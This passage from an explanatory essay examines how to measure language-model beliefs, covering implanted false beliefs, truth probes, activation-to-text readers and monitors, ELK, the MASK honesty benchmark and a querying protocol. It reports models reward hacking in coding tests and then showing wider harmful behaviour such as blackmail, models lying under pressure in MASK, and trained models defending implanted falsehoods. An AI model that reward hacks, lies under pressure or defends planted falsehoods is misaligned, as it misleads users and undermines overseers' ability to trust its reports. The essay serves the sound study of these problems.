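Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims by telling the models that they had just been trained on something false and asking them to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief substantially in models given the claims in a system prompt, but only slightly in models trained on documents. The trained models also usually kept their claims through a four-turn debate in which Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions, and they often argued back with supporting details from the invented world.

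Extra reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and instructed it to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions. In one case, its reasoning covered both oven temperatures and described 350°F as common advice, but its final answer was still the implanted 450°F.

Training instilled egregiously false claims less robustly. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated it. The training had apparently added a new answer without removing the old one, and the task determined which one the model used. This resembles the "fragmented" beliefs that some philosophers attribute to people.

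An answer constructed at query time could also withstand a user's challenge. If the training documents have changed everything the answer is based on, a model that works it out again will reach the same false conclusion. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, a user questioned the answer twice, the second time citing authoritative sources. A model given the false fact in its prompt gave it up more often than models trained on documents about that fact.

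### Truth probes on implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. The probes usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except when the false claim was egregious. But the probes did the same for claims in a system prompt, which the models readily abandoned under pressure. A truth probe's output can change with the context, as it did in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

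A stricter test looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every subject. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

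The implanted true claims were an important control, because without them a probe could have succeeded by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents. Some clues of this kind remained, however. The documents about false claims used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and one probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. A probe that detects a false claim may therefore be detecting how the documents presented it rather than the model's disbelief.

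Implanted claims can differ from ordinary knowledge in behaviour too. Training on the documents alone made models bring up the claim in loosely related conversations. Adding web pages and starting each document with a special marker reduced this but did not eliminate it. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, models often named the implanted one. Models usually learn ordinary facts from scattered mentions in a huge body of text, not from 20 million tokens on one subject after the rest of their training. Results for implanted claims may therefore not apply to what a model believed before the intervention.

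Sutradhar and Roger used a different method to read the activations, converting them into words the model is disposed to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared in the original model's activations when its prompt contained a false fact, but hardly at all in those of the model they had trained to accept such facts. This suggests that the trained model did not internally represent the fact as false while answering as if it were true, at least not in a form this method can detect.

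### Beliefs that fail to shape later training

A model that believes a claim should also interpret new training in light of it. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with a claim about reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by resorting to blackmail. Training them with a prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior.

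The researchers tried to produce the same protection by instilling a belief. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues by describing reward hacking favourably, applying this view to related tasks and defending it in debate. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it learned to cheat.

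The implanted belief did not reduce harmful behaviour. After learning to cheat, the four models with the belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of such behaviour, and the five without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents had already raised the score somewhat before the models learned to cheat, mostly on one of the ten measures. The gap remained when the researchers left that measure out.

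In a second experiment, documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model did not strongly hold. Learning to cheat made the model trained on these documents give reasons based on consequences much more often, but it had little effect on the original model's reasons. The documents could therefore create an association that affected later training, but they did not override the existing one between cheating and bad behaviour.

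Jose and Stastny suggest that a model's expressed view is easier to change than the associations behind it. If so, the model had stored a new answer to questions about reward hacking, but older associations still determined what it learned from cheating. Their documents came to about 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the model's original training data, and a larger or more specific set might have worked. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems. The documents may also have strengthened the link between reward hacking and the dangers of AI that they were supposed to break, since even a text that defends reward hacking discusses the two together.

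## Eliciting a model's beliefs

Jose and Stastny trained models that would defend reward hacking in a debate, but this view did little to change what the models learned from cheating. The models believed that reward hacking was helpful if belief is judged by what a model says, but mostly did not if it is judged by what else the view affects. Anyone who wants to find out what a model believes has to choose between such tests and decide whether the belief would belong to the weights, to one conversation or to a character that the model is playing.

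### What counts as a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether believing something requires an internal record of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view that it does with a robot whose memory contains a sentence meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O". The robot believes this because it stores the sentence and retrieves it when someone asks what water is made of. The encyclopedia illustrates the opposing view with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and behaves like anyone else. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes tax returns are due on April 15, even if nobody knows what is inside his head.

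Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, also start from behaviour. On their view, a system has a belief if attributing it, along with other beliefs and desires, makes the system's behaviour easier to predict. For example, the belief that a hurricane is coming explains why a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on food. Smolin and Wilder designed their statistical test with this view in mind.

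Interpretationists count an answer constructed at query time as a belief. On their view, a model that would reliably put the chance of an Istanbul earthquake at 40%, and give advice to match, already believes this before anyone asks. If belief instead requires a stored record, the belief begins only when the model works out the number, and until then it has beliefs only about the fault and past earthquakes. Answers that change with the wording of the question are a problem for both views. No single record explains them, and two incompatible interpretations may predict them equally well. Dennett and Davidson accept that there may then be no fact about which interpretation is right.

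The line between stored and assembled answers also depends on the form of the record. Moving a mountain north on a map changes its distance from every other landmark, while a list of sentences needs a separate correction for each distance. A map-like record would blur the line because it doesn't list the distances, yet a reader can easily get any of them from it. ROME's weight edits spread so poorly to related facts that models' facts look more like entries in a list, although damage from the editing method could also explain this.

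In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs inside the model because they consider its behaviour weak evidence. Researchers can pay people to report what they believe. Under one rule, a person who states a probability x receives $1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens and $1 − x² if it does not. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents on average from saying 70%, but only 70 cents from saying 100%. A language model can't collect the money and may not want it. Models that work as software agents now produce much more behaviour to interpret than the chatbots of 2024 did, but the problem with payment remains.

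Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to different degrees.

| Standard | What the representation must do | How truth probes have done |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be right where the model should know the answer | Well on simple facts |
| Coherence | Agree across equivalent sentences, and work for negations and combinations | Badly in early layers, better in middle ones |
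| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects | One direction covers many kinds of truth, but finding it took examples of each kind |
| Use | Affect the output as a belief would | Changing the activations changes some answers |

No single standard is enough, because a truth probe can do well on accuracy or coherence by detecting something other than truth, such as what most people accept. A model's view would be more interesting on questions such as whether most people benefit from multivitamins, but researchers can't score accuracy on these. They can still test coherence without knowing the answer, since the number of stars in the Milky Way, for example, must be either even or odd. To test use, they could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was relying on that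 representation.

All four standards concern sentences the model is already processing. An answer constructed at query time can meet all four, since none requires the verdict to exist before the question is asked. An answer that changes with the question's wording fails the coherence standard. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief has to be over time.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes lasting beliefs from active judgments. A lasting belief, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in a network's weights, while an active judgment would be in its activations. Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one claim arguably also believes "this claim or that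 one" for any second claim, so the list would be endless. One solution is to log only active judgments, but then an answer constructed at query time would appear in the log only once the model had worked it out.

Some philosophers also connect belief with consciousness. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationism allows artificial systems to have beliefs, but on Schwitzgebel's view a system with the right behaviour and no experiences would be a borderline case of belief. In the later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets this dispute aside by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which are measured with the same methods as beliefs.

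### Whose belief it is

The same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a conspiracy theorist in another, so no single set of beliefs predicts everything they do. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare other candidates for what holds the beliefs. A piece of hardware is a poor candidate, because one computer may serve many conversations at once and one conversation may move between data centres. They argue that the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens, is a better candidate. Chalmers prefers the thread of the conversation, which continues even if the service switches to another model partway through.

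Switching models partway through a conversation can change what is written next. When Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began. Suppose another model takes over after the words "His hunger". It has to process the transcript itself because it doesn't receive Claude's activations, and it might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. By the same reasoning, the new model would receive a verdict the first model had reached only if it had been written down, and even then the new model might not accept it.

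Beliefs might also belong to a persona, a stable character that a model can adopt in many conversations. Developers train chat models to adopt a helpful assistant persona by default. Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence that personas affect more than tone. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that tracked how much the model liked a task. This direction was strongly active for creative writing when the model was the default assistant, and for writing phishing emails when it had an "evil" persona. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models playing historical figures kept their representations of truth largely intact, while narrow training that made models broadly malicious changed those representations more.

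Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then shifted the cached activations at its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" every time. The model's persona apparently depended partly on those earlier activations.

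A belief may belong to the weights, to one instance, or to a persona, and each case requires a different measurement. A researcher can sample what the weights tend to produce in the default persona by asking the question in fresh conversations. To measure the belief of one instance, a researcher can copy the conversation and ask the question in the copy, which leaves the original unchanged. A persona's belief should reappear in other conversations where the model adopts that persona. An answer constructed at query time first arises in one instance, but if nearly every fresh instance constructs the same answer, the weights also have a stable disposition to produce it.

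### Honesty tests and the MASK benchmark

A model that states a falsehood may be lying or may just be wrong, so an honesty test needs to establish what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,500 examples for this purpose. Each contains a proposition known to be true or false, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", and a pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement.

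For most examples, the researchers measure the model's belief separately by asking about the proposition three times without pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two questions about related details. Another language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the answers given without pressure, provided those answers are consistent.

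When the neutral answers disagree, or the model answers that it doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief" and do not count a lie. This keeps many, but not all, guesses from counting as beliefs. A model that picked yes or no at random would give the same answer to three questions a quarter of the time, and to all five about 6% of the time. The check can also miss a real leaning, since a model that answers yes 90% of the time would give mixed answers to three questions in 27% of cases. Asking for a probability would distinguish this model from one that is guessing.

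Cases without a belief also affect how models compare.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 49% |

The benchmark's honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie. The tiny Llama model scores higher than Claude, but it gave a clear answer that could be compared with a consistent belief in only 27% of examples, and about half of those answers were lies. Across all the models, more training compute went with more frequent lying. This relationship weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, and it disappeared in a stricter version that ran each pressure prompt ten times.

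A model may answer a question consistently in neutral conversations without having worked out that answer when a prompt pressured it to say otherwise. Suppose a prompt pushes a model to write a museum leaflet claiming that Mozart died before the fall of the Bastille. In a neutral conversation, the model compares the two dates and says he was still alive, but it may not have compared them while writing the leaflet. If we call the leaflet a lie, we treat a conclusion the model could have drawn as a belief it already had. That is reasonable for a comparison of two dates, but doubtful for a conclusion that takes pages of reasoning.

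The pressure prompt could also change the belief itself. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered new evidence, which a model might reasonably accept. But some prompts give the model a role, and truth probes can give different results for the same claim when the role changes. The neutral answers may therefore reflect the beliefs of a different instance from the one that made the statement.

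As a check, the researchers followed GPT-4o's replies with a question that took it out of its role and let it admit to lying. Its reports agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because GPT-4o may have judged its statement false only when the follow-up question arrived, much as models name a secret number they never chose. Better evidence would come from a probe that found the true answer in the activations while the model was writing the false one, especially if patching showed that the model was using the true answer.

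### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an influential 2021 proposal by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tries to avoid relying on a model's own statements. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the predictor could correctly forecast footage of a diamond while representing internally that the diamond was gone.

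ARC wants to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers for situations they understand. But a reporter that translates what the predictor has represented would do no better in training than one that infers what a person watching the footage would think. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases nobody can supply a reliable label.

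The researchers considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalizing reporters that do a lot of computation. If the predictor has already computed that the thief took the diamond, reading this off should take less computation than simulating a person's reasoning. For each proposal, however, they could describe a case where it would fail.

This approach depends on the predictor's activations containing the answer. They plausibly contain the diamond's location, because it affects what the camera will show if someone moves the picture. They are less likely to contain the answer to a question such as whether a different lock would have stopped the thief, because the predictor may never need that answer to make its predictions. They might contain only the facts needed to work it out, such as the type of lock and the thief's tools.

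The reporter would then have to work out the answer itself. Its own assumptions would influence the result, and a penalty on computation would no longer favour honest answers, since they would also require computation. The goal would change from translating the predictor's stored beliefs to predicting what it would conclude if it processed the question. A researcher could compare the reporter's answers with the predictor's own, but only if the predictor can answer such questions.

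### Tools that translate activations into text

Several newer methods turn activations into ordinary language. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues used one called Patchscopes in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They replaced the "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x" with an activation vector from a model's reasoning, then had the model continue the text. If the continuation mentioned Paris, they counted the vector as encoding Paris.

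Researchers took vectors from every layer and token of a model's reasoning and calculated the share that encoded each of two competing answers. For example, they told a model that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital. If 15% of the vectors led to "Paris" and 5% to "New York", Paris would be dominant by 10 percentage points. In Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, this measure predicted the final answer. Strengthening one of the answers in the activations made the model choose it in 67–85% of cases, so the representations affected the outcome.

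Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs as representations that emerge in response to an input, so their results do not show that a belief existed before the question. Their measure may also count mentions as beliefs. A model that discusses New York at length to reject it will produce many vectors that translate as "New York". They average over the whole reasoning to limit the effect of brief mentions, but this would not help with a long discussion. The vectors also translate as concepts, such as "Paris", rather than claims. Chalmers warns that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could represent either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

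Other tools give the activations of the model under study to a second model, the reader, which a researcher can then question. The researcher can ask about whole claims, but the reader may construct the answer itself. Suppose the reader receives the activations at "metre" in the Alder Mill passage and is asked how likely the first model thinks another flood is. If those activations contain the flood dates and the height of the embankment, the reader can make its own forecast and report it as the first model's. The same problem arises when the reader is a copy of the first model, because the copy can construct an answer that the original had not constructed.

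To test whether the reader's answer comes from the model under study, researchers can replace the activations with the original text and see whether the reader does just as well. They can also give the model under study knowledge that the reader lacks. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) found that readers could pass existing benchmarks without access to the activations. In controlled experiments, the readers' descriptions often reflected what the reader knew instead of what the model under study knew.

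For estimates, researchers could train the reader on a false rule, such as that higher embankments lead to more flooding behind them, while leaving the model under study unchanged. If the reader reported that the model's forecast rose with embankment height, the reader would be making the inference itself. If it reported that the forecast fell, it would be getting at least the direction of the effect from the model's activations.

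A reader that does some of the inference itself could still be useful for monitoring, since a monitor only has to flag conversations for closer inspection. Claims about what the model itself had concluded need these stricter tests.

### A protocol for one proposition

Most people who want to know what a model believes have no access to its activations and can only ask it. For example, they might ask how likely it is that an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more will occur within 100 kilometres of Istanbul before 2040. The magnitude, distance and date matter because different answers to a vaguer question might reflect different interpretations of it.

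The following procedure takes 350 replies. It measures the default assistant, so memory and web search should be off, and each question should go in a fresh conversation unless a step says otherwise.

1. Ask for the probability in four neutral wordings, 25 times each. Have other people check beforehand that the wordings are equivalent.
2. Ask 50 times for the probability that no such earthquake will occur, and subtract each reply from 100%.
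3. Ask whether the earthquake is "likely or unlikely" ten times, then "unlikely or likely" ten times.
4. Offer four bets, ten times each. Then put the same four decisions as stated thresholds, also ten times each.
5. Ask the model to reason about the risk without giving a number, and do this ten times. Make five copies of each conversation and ask for a probability in every copy.
6. Repeat one of the wordings 25 times after a long conversation about something else, and 25 times after a conversation in which the assistant argued that the city is safe.

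As in Smolin and Wilder's study, the stakes of each bet set its threshold. Bets that gain 4, 2 or 1 points against a loss of 1 have thresholds of 20%, 33.3% and 50%. A bet that gains 1 point against a loss of 2 has a threshold of 66.7%. A model with an estimate of 40% should accept the first two and decline the others. The second bet is equivalent to an instruction to recommend emergency preparations if the probability is at least 33.3%. For the strongest models, one stated probability already predicts most such decisions, so the bets are mainly useful for finding exceptions.

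If the replies to one wording have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 25 replies has a standard error of 2 points. A 3-point difference between two wordings could easily be due to chance, while a 15-point difference almost certainly is not. The experimenter should decide in advance how much disagreement to tolerate. A difference between 38% and 43% may not matter to someone writing a newspaper article, but it could matter to an insurer setting a price.

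| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The wordings average 38–43%, the reversed question implies 42%, the decisions switch between 33% and 50%, and different pieces of reasoning lead to similar numbers | A settled estimate of about 40%, which could be stored or assembled |
| The stated probabilities agree on 40% and the model follows the stated thresholds, but it declines the bet with a threshold of 33% | An estimate of about 40% and a reluctance to bet |
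| The model gives 40% for an earthquake and 40% for no earthquake | Either no single estimate, or an estimate of 50% and a habit of understating whichever outcome the question names |
| The wordings have similar averages, but some pieces of reasoning lead to about 20% and others to about 60% | No settled estimate in the weights, although each instance forms one |
| Replies to every wording range from 10% to 90%, even after the same reasoning | No settled belief |
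| Fresh conversations agree on 40%, but the answer is 15% after the assistant has argued that the city is safe | A settled estimate in fresh conversations, and either a role or a changed belief in the other one |

The decisions can help interpret the third result. If the model accepts the bets with thresholds of 20% and 33%, is equally likely to accept or decline the one at 50%, and declines the one at 67%, an estimate of 50% explains its replies well. If its decisions also change with the wording, the experimenter should report the answers separately rather than combine them into one number.

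Having no settled belief is different from believing that the chance is 50%. A model that answers 50% every time, and whose decisions switch near that probability, has a settled estimate. If another model's answers range from 10% to 90%, their average may also be 50%, and that average may be a useful forecast because averaging removes some errors. But reporting that this model believes the chance is 50% would be misleading, because few of its instances may have given that answer.

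Even the most consistent result in the table doesn't show whether the model had the estimate before it was asked. Finding that out requires experiments on the model's activations or training.

### Keeping a record of past answers

A developer who needs a model to give the same answer next month can use software that saves the claim and the answer, then adds them to the context when the subject comes up again. The system as a whole then stores the answer, even if the weights don't. An early example is *BeliefBank* (2021), by Nora Kassner and colleagues, which kept a model's past answers in an external memory. A separate program looked for contradictions among these answers and changed some of them to make the set more consistent.

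Herrmann and Levinstein expect stability over time to matter more for models with persistent memory. But once the software keeps a record of earlier answers, consistent answers are no longer good evidence about the model, because it may just be repeating what the software gave it. The first answer could be as arbitrary as the first price that students in Ariely and colleagues' study named for listening to an unpleasant sound, and later answers would still agree with it.

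A developer can reduce this risk by saving an estimate based on many fresh conversations instead of the first reply. The record should include the date and the main reasons, so that the model can revise the estimate when one of those reasons no longer holds. Occasionally asking the same question with the store switched off would show whether the model still reaches the recorded answer.
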